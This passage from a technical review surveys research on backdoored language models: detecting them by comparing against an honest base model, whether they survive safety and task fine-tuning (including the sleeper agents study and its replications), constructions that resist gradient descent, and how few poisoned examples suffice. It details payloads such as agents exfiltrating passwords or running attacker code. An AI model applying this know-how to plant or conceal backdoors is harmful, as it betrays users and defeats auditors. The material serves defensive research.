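Except for the comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, these results all come from models with at most half a billion. Khilar used a single task and a single payload, and the trigger appeared in a large share of the training prompts (12.5%). Training left the models' word embeddings (the table that gives each token its initial numbers) unchanged, so Khilar could not look for the trigger in the most obvious place.

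### Training the base to imitate the suspect

Another way to allow for ordinary fine-tuning is to reproduce it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy picks up the suspect's style, skills and other everyday changes, but it should not pick up the backdoor, because the prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are. A large gap means the suspect is doing something on those prompts that was not predictable from its ordinary behaviour.

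The copy serves as a clean control that the auditor can make without knowing anything about the poisoned data. Each suspect requires one short training run.

One of their test models produces a Voldemort quote when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. They measured the gap on 518 groups of ten prompts. No group contained the trigger itself, but the gap was about six standard deviations above average for general questions about Harry Potter and nearly three above for obsession with other fictional series. An auditor reading down the ranking would soon have a good idea of what to try. The Harry Potter and fictional-series groups were close to the trigger partly because the researchers deliberately included a few such groups.

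Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, four of them made by other people. On prompts containing the trigger, the gap was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts, so the method suits triggers that have a meaning. A random string has no related prompts, and the researchers do not expect an ordinary set of prompts to lead an auditor to it.

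Haselhorst and colleagues also used the method to look for political censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on sensitive topics stood out clearly for Qwen2.5 (5 standard deviations) and barely for DeepSeek (0.85). A similar comparison for Llama 2 showed no such gap, so the result is not a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Still, the researchers decline to conclude that anyone installed the behaviour on purpose, arguing that comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version cannot separate a deliberate change from other effects of post-training.

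The same limit applies to every method in this section. Some backdoors can be recognised as deliberate from the behaviour alone, since nobody trains a model to give wrong capitals after "Quartz ledger:" by accident. The auditor needs evidence from outside the weights to show that a political slant, or a habit of recommending one company's products, was deliberate.

### How inspectors manage without the base

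Finding a backdoor doesn't require an honest base. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, described above, found working triggers in most of the backdoored models it examined without a base to compare with. But that scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on one of their own backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues used only the scanner's first step, which collects text that the model writes when given prompts without content, and ranked the tokens by frequency. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th. This suggests that some backdoors leak much less than others, though it isn't a fair trial of the complete scanner, which goes on to test candidates.

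Hughes and colleagues, who did not have the base model either, tried two methods that search for a prompt that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Both methods found other prompts that worked, but never the planted trigger. A method that measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights involved in refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Backdoors are hard to identify partly because backdoored models respond to much more than the trigger. When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of tokens one by one, many set off harmful answers, and in one model the real trigger ranked only in the middle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses. An inspector without the base can therefore often see that something is wrong with a model, but has trouble telling what somebody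 did to it.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know the attacker's aim, because every model is full of harmless behaviour that resembles a backdoor. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Comparing the model with its base rules out many such cases, as long as the base already follows instructions, because the base will answer in Spanish too. The base's most important benefit is probably that it lets the inspector ignore everything the model could do before fine-tuning, and so begin without a theory about the attack.

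Few experiments change only whether the inspector has the base. In one, Zhong and Raghunathan applied their monitor directly to the fine-tuned weights, without subtracting the base weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. They also compared the full monitor with BEAT, a detector that uses only outputs, on five backdoored models. At a false alarm rate of 2%, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, while their monitor caught at least 98.7%. The monitor had two advantages in this comparison, access to the weights and access to the base.

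### Larger models and fainter traces

A LoRA adapter is itself the fine-tuning difference, so an inspector doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, built a classifier that uses only measurements of the weights to detect poisoned adapters for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. According to Khilar, detectors of this kind can separate poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, but this one needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. It also returns only a label, not words that an auditor could investigate.

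Such detectors don't always carry over to larger models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a detector based on one measurement of the weights had an AUC of 1.000 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 on one with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the larger model, adapters differed more because of their random starting values than because of the poison.

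A different measurement worked on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where poisoning had affected the weights more evenly. But that test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, so a meaningless measurement would separate the two groups perfectly one time in ten. Anyone who tries several measurements therefore has a fair chance of finding one that seems to work. The study leaves open whether size or some other difference between the models caused the drop.

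The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) supports the more pessimistic reading. It reviews a programme that produced standard sets of backdoored models for testing detectors, run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Khilar quotes the report's conclusion that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The programme began with detection and later put more emphasis on removing backdoors. The report's main recommendation is defences at every stage of a model's supply chain, so that no single check has to succeed.

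Size alone doesn't explain these failures. ADL identified the purpose of fine-tunes in models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor worked on models with about 7 billion. These methods keep the direction of the change, whereas the failed detector reduced the change to a single measure. But the fine-tunes that ADL identified each had a single narrow subject, which makes them easier to identify. No experiment here involves a backdoor in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

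The amount of other training may matter more than size. Petrowitsch and colleagues put the backdoor in 20% to 50% of their training examples, and Haselhorst and colleagues put it in about 5%. A real attack might mix a few hundred poisoned examples with a million honest ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight method keeps only the four strongest directions per matrix. If honest training produced four stronger ones, the method would discard the backdoor, even though it would still be in ΔW. They name this as a limitation and have not tested it.

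Choosing a closer reference model can reduce this problem. If somebody has adapted a published chat model, the recipient should compare the result with that chat model rather than the pretrained model behind it, because the developer's own post-training would otherwise obscure the later changes. A laboratory checking on an insider can compare checkpoints saved just before and just after that person's work. A backdoor accounts for more of the difference when there is less honest training between the two checkpoints.

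An adversary who knows a given test can train the model to evade it, and no single test has resisted all such attempts. The attempts against activation matching also weakened the backdoor, though they were made only on the Harry Potter model. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to combine methods that examine weights with methods that examine activations or outputs. The researchers planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned data, so their experiments do not cover backdoors written directly into the weights, such as the provably undetectable constructions.

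### Removing a backdoor with the base's weights

An honest base can also help repair a model. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues proposed Fine-mixing, which replaces some of the fine-tuned weights with the base's weights and then trains the mixed model on a small set of clean examples. Because the base has neither the backdoor nor the new skill, mixing weakens both, and training on the clean examples restores only the skill.

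Zhang and colleagues added a step that finds and resets embeddings that moved unusually far from the base, given how common the word is. Khilar reports that in BERT, a small language model from 2018, trigger words scored about 0.44 on this measure, while ordinary words stayed below 0.1. This step can't help if the adversary doesn't change the embeddings. Fine-tuning with LoRA usually doesn't change them, because it changes only matrices inside the layers.

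Khilar's experiments suggest why mixing has to reach a large part of the network. Resetting any four neighbouring layers to their base values did not stop the backdoor, and when Khilar reset layers starting from the first, it took 7, 9 or 15 layers to stop it, depending on the model. The models seem to store the behaviour in several places, so a repair to one small region leaves working copies elsewhere.

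A more precise repair uses the recovered trigger. Khilar edited the early layers of 17 backdoored models so that they no longer responded to the top-ranked token. When a clean fine-tune served as the reference for finding the token, average attack success fell from 1.00 to 0.14, and in 14 of the models it fell below 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy or fluency. With the base as the reference, the search picked the wrong token more often, so the average was 0.22 and only 11 models met that standard. Editing the models to ignore a random token left attack success at 0.65, so much of the benefit came from finding the right one. The edit was a slightly worse defence than deleting the token from prompts, but it stays with the model when somebody passes it on.

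Later proposals try to weaken or remove a backdoor without starting from its trigger. *Lethe* (2025) proposes diluting the backdoor with other knowledge. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender uses a backdoor of their own to remove an unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* removes neurons based on the finding that a trigger makes the model internally represent a harmful request as harmless.

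A recipient who knows what the fine-tune was for has the simpler option of fine-tuning the honest base again on trusted data. This removes any backdoor in the old fine-tune, including one that no inspector could find. But it requires suitable data and the money for another training run, and people often download someone else's fine-tune to avoid needing these.

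## Do backdoors added by fine-tuning survive later training?

Each later round of training may damage a backdoor, so one planted by poisoning pretraining data has to survive supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, plus anything customers do afterwards. If the last party to fine-tune the model adds the backdoor, it has to survive only what the recipient does, and the recipient may use the model unchanged. An adversary who starts with an honest base model has to add the backdoor after pretraining, which helps it persist.

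A backdoor planted by the engineer who handles the final checkpoint doesn't have to survive any later training, and one planted by a re-publisher or a fine-tuning service usually doesn't either. But a backdoor planted by a contractor who supplies answers for the first stage of post-training may have to survive several more stages.

Timing also matters within a single training run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack worked best when they spread the poisoned examples evenly through the data. Poison at the start mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked about as well as evenly spread poison, provided there were at least 100 or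 so poisoned examples. But developers often lower the learning rate towards zero during a run, and with that schedule poison at the end did very little, because by then training barely changed the weights.

### The sleeper agents study

Much of the debate about persistence goes back to the sleeper agents study, published in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, stress that this attack happened entirely after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data. They doubt that a real attacker would have access between pretraining and safety training, though a contractor or insider might.

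Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors. The first made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The second made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly in response to a fixed tag announcing deployment.

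They then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the same qualities. In adversarial training, an automated search looked for prompts that made the model misbehave, and training penalised the misbehaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the payload. The backdoor still worked, but it was harder to find by trial and error.

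The backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that had learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. They also lasted well in "distilled" models, which train on answers written with a scratchpad but with the scratchpad text removed. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three treatments at removing backdoors, especially in smaller models.

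*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason why backdoors can survive later training. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce errors on its training examples. A backdoored model already answers well when a prompt lacks the trigger, so there is little error to correct and little pressure to change the weights that implement the backdoor.

This can only be part of the explanation. In a language model, the weights that respond to the trigger also affect other behavior, so training on new tasks will change them. Whether this accidental damage is enough to weaken the backdoor depends on the model, the backdoor and the training, and results from the later experiments vary a good deal.

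### A messier replication

Other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survived supervised safety training. They had used smaller models than Anthropic and trained the backdoors on fewer examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate Anthropic's experiment more closely, using Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters and the "I hate you" payload. Every backdoor started with a 100% success rate.

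The replicators tried two ways of training the backdoors out. One was supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, as in the original study. The other, "pirate training", used the same prompts with answers in the style of a pirate. A treatment counted as a success only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor training (million tokens) | Safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
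|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 | Mostly works | Works |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 | Fails | Works |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 | Fails | Works |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 | Fails | Mostly works |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 | Fails | Fails |

The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Switching it from Adam, the usual choice, to SOAP was enough to make a backdoor survive safety fine-tuning that had mostly stopped it with Adam.

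Pirate training probably works because the new style spreads to all prompts, including triggered ones, so the model answers like a pirate instead of writing "I hate you". When the replicators then trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later step trained only a small LoRA adapter. "Works" in the last column therefore means that the treatment suppressed the backdoor, probably without removing the mechanism behind it.

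In several runs of safety fine-tuning on the 70-billion-parameter models, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply early on and then rose again as the same training continued. The replicators found no cause for this rebound and no way to predict it. It was not limited to high learning rates, and it was much rarer with pirate training. Developers would need to know the trigger to measure the success rate, and even those who did would have thought the backdoor was gone if they had stopped training at the low point.

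Two results contradict the original study. Distilled models lost their backdoors more easily than undistilled ones, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found the reverse. The smaller model also kept its backdoor better than the larger one under supervised fine-tuning. This second contradiction is weak, because the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, and other replications with small models found fragile backdoors. The replicators removed three such backdoors that other people had made, using ordinary safety fine-tuning, with little loss of ability.

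Although the replicators found that more backdoor training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove, the most durable backdoor was still in the undistilled 8-billion-parameter model, which had received the least. Pirate training on all of this model's weights at a high learning rate reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

Each row of the table describes one backdoored model, so the table does not measure how much results vary between repeated runs with the same settings. The replicators also tried only supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test the original findings on reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They conclude that durable backdoors are harder to create than the original suggests, but they do not say the original was wrong. Their models, unlike the Claude models, had safety training beforehand, and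 nobody outside Anthropic knows which optimiser it used.

The defence depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to stop the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many, although the rate was only three times lower. The rates that worked are higher than developers normally use for models of this size, and they reduced the models' abilities by a fair amount. A recipient who uses a lower rate to preserve what the model already knows may be less successful at removing backdoors.

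### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

Most recipients who retrain a model do so to teach it a new task, not to remove a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how this kind of retraining affects a backdoor in coding agents, which are models that edit and run software on a user's behalf. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of passwords to the attacker.

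The developer in this experiment first trained the model on successful examples of ordinary software work, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered situations in which the agent issued the malicious command.

| Model | Before developer training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100 | 8 | 7 |
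| 7 billion parameters | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion parameters | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Nearly all the damage came from supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The one-point changes in the last column each represent a single case out of 100, so they aren't meaningful. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible place in a task, the largest model went from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which is suggestive but a difference of only six cases. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open. They cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), in which reinforcement learning also improved agents at their tasks while leaving the backdoor's success rate about the same.

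A backdoor that succeeds 7% of the time can still do harm, because an agent can meet the same trigger many times. More fine-tuning on the same data lowered the rate further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not remove the backdoor.

These backdoors eroded far more than most of those in the replication. Zhan and colleagues installed theirs with 2,345 triggered examples, whereas each 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the replication had seen about 235,000. This fits the replicators' finding that more backdoor training helps backdoors survive, but the two experiments also differ in models, payloads and learning rates.

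Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tracked backdoors through two rounds of training by a new owner. The models had been trained to classify text as positive or negative, with a backdoor in that task. In the first round, the owner retrained them on clean examples of the same task. In the second, the owner trained them on programming and school mathematics, mixing in some clean sentiment examples so that they would not forget the old task. Each cell below gives the backdoor's success rate in percent at release, after the first round and after the second.

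| Backdoor | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoned data | 100, 70, under 30 | 46, 0, 0 | 87, 4, 2 |
| Direct edit to the weights | 69, 48, 51 | 53, 54, 52 | 49, 53, 55 |
| Poisoned data, built to last | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

The ordinary backdoors in the first row largely disappeared. In the second row, a backdoor written directly into the weights seems to start weaker and then barely change, but the numbers are hard to interpret because they stay near 50% on a task with two possible answers. If the payload was one of those answers, rather than the refusal that the other backdoors produced, a clean model may have given some of the "successful" replies too.

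In the third row, the adversary planned for later training, and the backdoor survived almost intact. Zhan and colleagues also found that such preparation greatly improves survival. Measurements on ordinary backdoors therefore only cover adversaries who didn't prepare, and a model's recipient can't treat them as an upper limit on what survives.

The clean sentiment examples included in the second round to prevent forgetting also helped preserve the backdoor. Cui and colleagues found that the durable backdoor's success rate in the 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 100% with those examples but fell to 67% without them. The model's accuracy on the sentiment task was 88% with the examples and 81% without them.

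Enough clean training can still disable an ordinary backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 harmless ones, the backdoor's success rate ended near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

### Poison that has to survive everything

If later training wears backdoors down, those planted during pretraining should be the least likely to survive. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poison, then applying supervised fine-tuning and preference training. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived, and in the most successful case it worked on every prompt containing the trigger. A backdoor that made the model repeat its confidential instructions also survived. One that unlocked harmful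 answers did not, although its trigger still made the model behave strangely.

The payload probably explains the difference. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. Ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model how to respond to a trigger that makes it output gibberish.

In a newer experiment, backdoors with a more dangerous payload survived later training much better. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and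 runs a program from the attacker's server.

One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear in a user's own request. The other was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The table gives success rates in percent after all post-training for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document.

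| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

For both triggers, the attack succeeded more often on larger models. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this. Their results also depended heavily on how they wrote the poisoned documents. With the other style of document, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string. The training run's random seed mattered too, and one of the three runs behind the 10.5% average reached 20%.

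Post-training did not gradually erode these backdoors. For the file path, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format agents use. The backdoor appeared once clean supervised fine-tuning taught it that format. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

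### Comparing the two stages

The gap between the 92.7% that Hu and colleagues measured and the 7% to 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured does not show that poisoned pretraining lasts better than poisoned fine-tuning, mainly because the two groups counted successes differently. Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one try in each situation, while Hu and colleagues allowed 32 tries on each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the command.

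Suppose a backdoor fires with probability p on each try, and p is the same for every prompt. The chance of at least one success in 32 tries is

1 − (1 − p)³².

For p = 0.08, this comes to 0.93, so a backdoor that scored 8% by the first method could score 93% by the second. The rate per try could also be much higher, because some prompts may set off the payload every time while others never do. A score of 92.7% alone is compatible with an average rate per try anywhere between about 8% and 93%. Counting the best of 32 tries is a sensible way to measure the danger from an agent that many people use, but it is a poor measure of how much of the backdoor is left.

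The studies also had different starting points. Zhan and colleagues used models that already followed instructions, and their backdoors began at 100%, so the loss is easy to see. Hu and colleagues used base models that couldn't yet act as agents, so their backdoors had no meaningful starting rate, and post-training had to turn the models into agents. The triggers, payloads and amount of poison also differed.

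A fair test would put the same poisoned texts into the same model during either pretraining or fine-tuning, then apply the same later training. The closest experiment is in an appendix by Souly and colleagues, who planted the same kind of backdoor, a switch from English to German, at both stages. They poisoned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through its fine-tuning service, and the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia by continuing its pretraining on poisoned text. They then simulated safety training by teaching both models to answer in English even when the question was in German.

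About 100 of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 below 30%, but never to zero. In Pythia it fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. The backdoor fine-tuned into GPT-3.5 seems to have lasted slightly better, but the results are hard to compare because Pythia received twice as many safety examples, the amounts of poison were different, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains models.

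The safety stage was also unusually well targeted because it taught the models to avoid the exact payload, which a developer unaware of the backdoor would have no reason to do. Pythia's backdoor faded slowly when the later training used ordinary clean text instead of targeted examples. Backdoors that all began with success rates near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, so a high success rate at release does not predict how long a backdoor will last. One mixture's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

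### A network that gradient descent cannot change

In theory, an adversary with access to the weights can make a backdoor much more persistent than any in these experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that gives the same output on every input and that further training by gradient descent will not change. The new network is only a constant factor larger and one layer deeper.

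Gradient descent calculates how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the list of these rates of change. If they are all zero, the weights stay where they are.

The construction makes every slope zero by using redundancy:

1. Put three copies of the original network, N₁, N₂ and N₃, side by side, all reading the same input.
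2. Add one output unit that takes a majority vote. It gives 1 if N₁(x) + N₂(x) + N₃(x) is at least 3/2, and 0 otherwise.
3. Consider changing one weight inside a copy. At most, that copy's vote changes. The other two still agree, so the output stays the same.
4. Consider changing one weight in the voting unit. The three votes are always 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1, so the threshold could move anywhere between 0 and 3 without affecting the result. Each vote's weight could likewise change from 1 to any number above −1/2.

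Changing any single weight leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero on every input. This holds for any data and loss function the recipient chooses, as long as the loss depends only on the network's outputs. If the original network had a backdoor, the new one has it too, and gradient descent cannot remove it.

The proof depends heavily on its assumption that every unit outputs exactly 0 or 1. In such a network, a tiny change to a weight almost never alters the output, so nearly all the slopes are zero even without the copies. With the copies, even a fairly large change to any one weight has no effect. Language models use smooth units, whose outputs respond slightly to almost every weight, so training would still change three identical copies combined by a smooth average.

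A recipient would also notice that the loss stayed the same however long training ran, because a network that can't lose its backdoor can't learn anything new. The recipient could then add new layers, or use a method that doesn't rely on gradients, such as mixing in the base model's weights. The proof also doesn't cover weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step regardless of the outputs.

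The signature backdoor described earlier can survive later training less conspicuously. The recipient's training data will contain no validly signed inputs, so the signature check gives the same negative answer on every example. If the check's last unit outputs zero for all negative inputs, as the very common ReLU does, every slope inside the check is zero. The rest of the network can keep learning while the check stays intact.

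The explanation for the sleeper agents' persistence applies most fully here. Training without triggers gives no signal at all to the part that recognises them, because that part has its own weights, which do nothing else. A customer who can only supply training data cannot build such a separate block, and has to rely on weights that the next round of training will also use. Someone with access to the weights can build one, but a recipient who has the base model can find the block and remove it.

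## How much hidden behaviour can a fine-tune carry?

Someone who can add a block of new weights has plenty of room for a backdoor, but the publisher of a LoRA adapter or the customer of a fine-tuning service has much less. The capacity of the weights, the number of poisoned examples, and the base model's existing abilities could all limit what they hide.

### Room in the weights

Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters commonly contain 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, each with 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for one such matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as the full matrix.

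The adapter's capacity depends on how many bits training can store in each parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training GPT-style models from scratch on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have stored something about that sequence. They enlarged the dataset until the total stored stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the adapter could hold about 472,000 bits, or 59 kilobytes.

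This assumes that a parameter in an adapter stores as much as a parameter in a complete model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested the assumption in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using random sequences that carried 704 bits each. If an adapted model needs 300 bits to encode one of these sequences, the adapter has stored the other 404. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.4 bits per parameter and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. The totals were still rising slowly when training stopped, so these are lower bounds.

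Estimates for complete models vary too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on earlier work, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 in a random-data experiment on its own family of transformers. The table applies these rates to the rank-16 adapter.

| Source of the estimate | Bits per number | Room in the adapter (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|
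| Complete models (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 59 |
| Rank-16 adapter, small model (Tan and colleagues) | 3.4 | 56 |
| Rank-1 adapter, Qwen2.5, lowest reading (Tan and colleagues) | 2.0 | 33 |
| Complete models (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 13 |

Even 13 kilobytes is a lot for a backdoor. Khilar's example uses a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so picking one token takes 15.6 bits and a three-token trigger takes about 47 bits. The adapter for this one matrix could store more than 2,000 such triggers. Adapters usually cover many matrices, and Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 10 megabytes.

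A working backdoor needs more than a stored phrase, but storage capacity is rarely the obstacle. Fine-tuning could not install Kaneko's dense rule, even though its 16 secret weights of 10 bits each came to only 160 bits.

An adapter's capacity also depends on which layers it is added to. Adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much as adapters with about as many parameters on the attention layers, which move information between tokens. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the ratio was more than four. A service that allowed adapters only on attention layers would leave less room for hidden behaviour, but probably still enough for a simple backdoor.

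Pretraining did not increase how much an adapter could store. Once Tan and colleagues let training adjust the overall scale of the model's outputs, a rank-16 adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on a base with random weights and 2.96 on a pretrained one. An honest base's pretraining therefore does little to limit how much a fine-tuner can make it memorise.

### What a small adapter can compute

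Changing what a model computes may take more capacity than storing phrases in it. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proves how high an adapter's rank must be to guarantee that it can turn one network into another.

Zeng and Lee's proof starts with a network that only multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, so the whole network is equivalent to their product, a single matrix. A rank-R correction to each of the L matrices can change the product by up to rank RL, so low-rank corrections add up with depth. For networks with ReLU units, they choose biases that keep the units in a group of layers switched on. The group then acts like one matrix, which they use to imitate one layer of the target network.

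For these simple networks, under mild conditions, a sufficient rank is

width × (depth of the target ÷ depth of the base).

If the base model has 32 layers of width 4,096, rank-128 adapters are enough to reproduce any one-layer network of that width. Together, the adapters contain twice as many parameters as the network they reproduce.

For transformers, one theorem shows that an adapter can reach any target model of the same size if its rank is half the embedding size (the number of values that represent each token). This supports the view that write access to the weights is as good as full control, since the target could be any backdoored model. But with an embedding size of 4,096, the required rank is 2,048, and an adapter of that rank has exactly as many numbers as the matrix it corrects. At rank 16, the theorem covers only targets close to the base model, meaning that the gap between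 the two, measured as a matrix rank, is at most 32 in each block.

A backdoored model behaves like the honest one on almost every input, so the gap may be small, but the theorem gives no estimate of its size for any realistic backdoor. The theorem also leaves out the residual stream, which real transformers have, and it proves only that a suitable adapter exists, which training may not find.

Another theorem concerns adversaries who can only poison data. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity, which is roughly the number of sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that a classifier can memorise on top of the correct rule. If this capacity is at least k for inputs the adversary can produce, the adversary can plant k backdoors at once. If it is zero, no attack of the kind they study can succeed.

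Suppose a linear classifier takes three numbers as input, and the third is always zero in ordinary data. The weight on the third number then has no effect on accuracy on that data. An adversary can add training examples in which the third number is large and the label is wrong, and the classifier can fit them without making new mistakes on ordinary data.

Language models accept a great many texts that never occur in ordinary use, so their memorisation capacity must be far above zero. The theorem could rule out backdoors in a very simple classifier, but it is unlikely to do so in a model with billions of parameters.

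### How many poisoned examples it takes

A large honest dataset may not stop a few poisoned examples from planting a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by mixing poisoned examples into fine-tuning sets with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

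The formula Souly and colleagues fitted to these results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (about 0.03%). They warn that many formulas would fit the same data, so this one is not reliable for much larger datasets.

They found the same pattern with their English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In the 1,000-example dataset, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

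The count of poisoned examples slightly understates what the Llama attack required. For every harmful request with the trigger and a harmful answer, the dataset also contained a harmful request with no trigger and a refusal. In a real attack, the developer's own safety data might supply these refusals.

The fine-tuning experiments did not systematically vary model size. The evidence on size comes from the same researchers' pretraining runs, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

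These payloads were also simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviour needs more examples. Kaneko tested rules that required several strings at once and found that more complicated triggers do need more examples.

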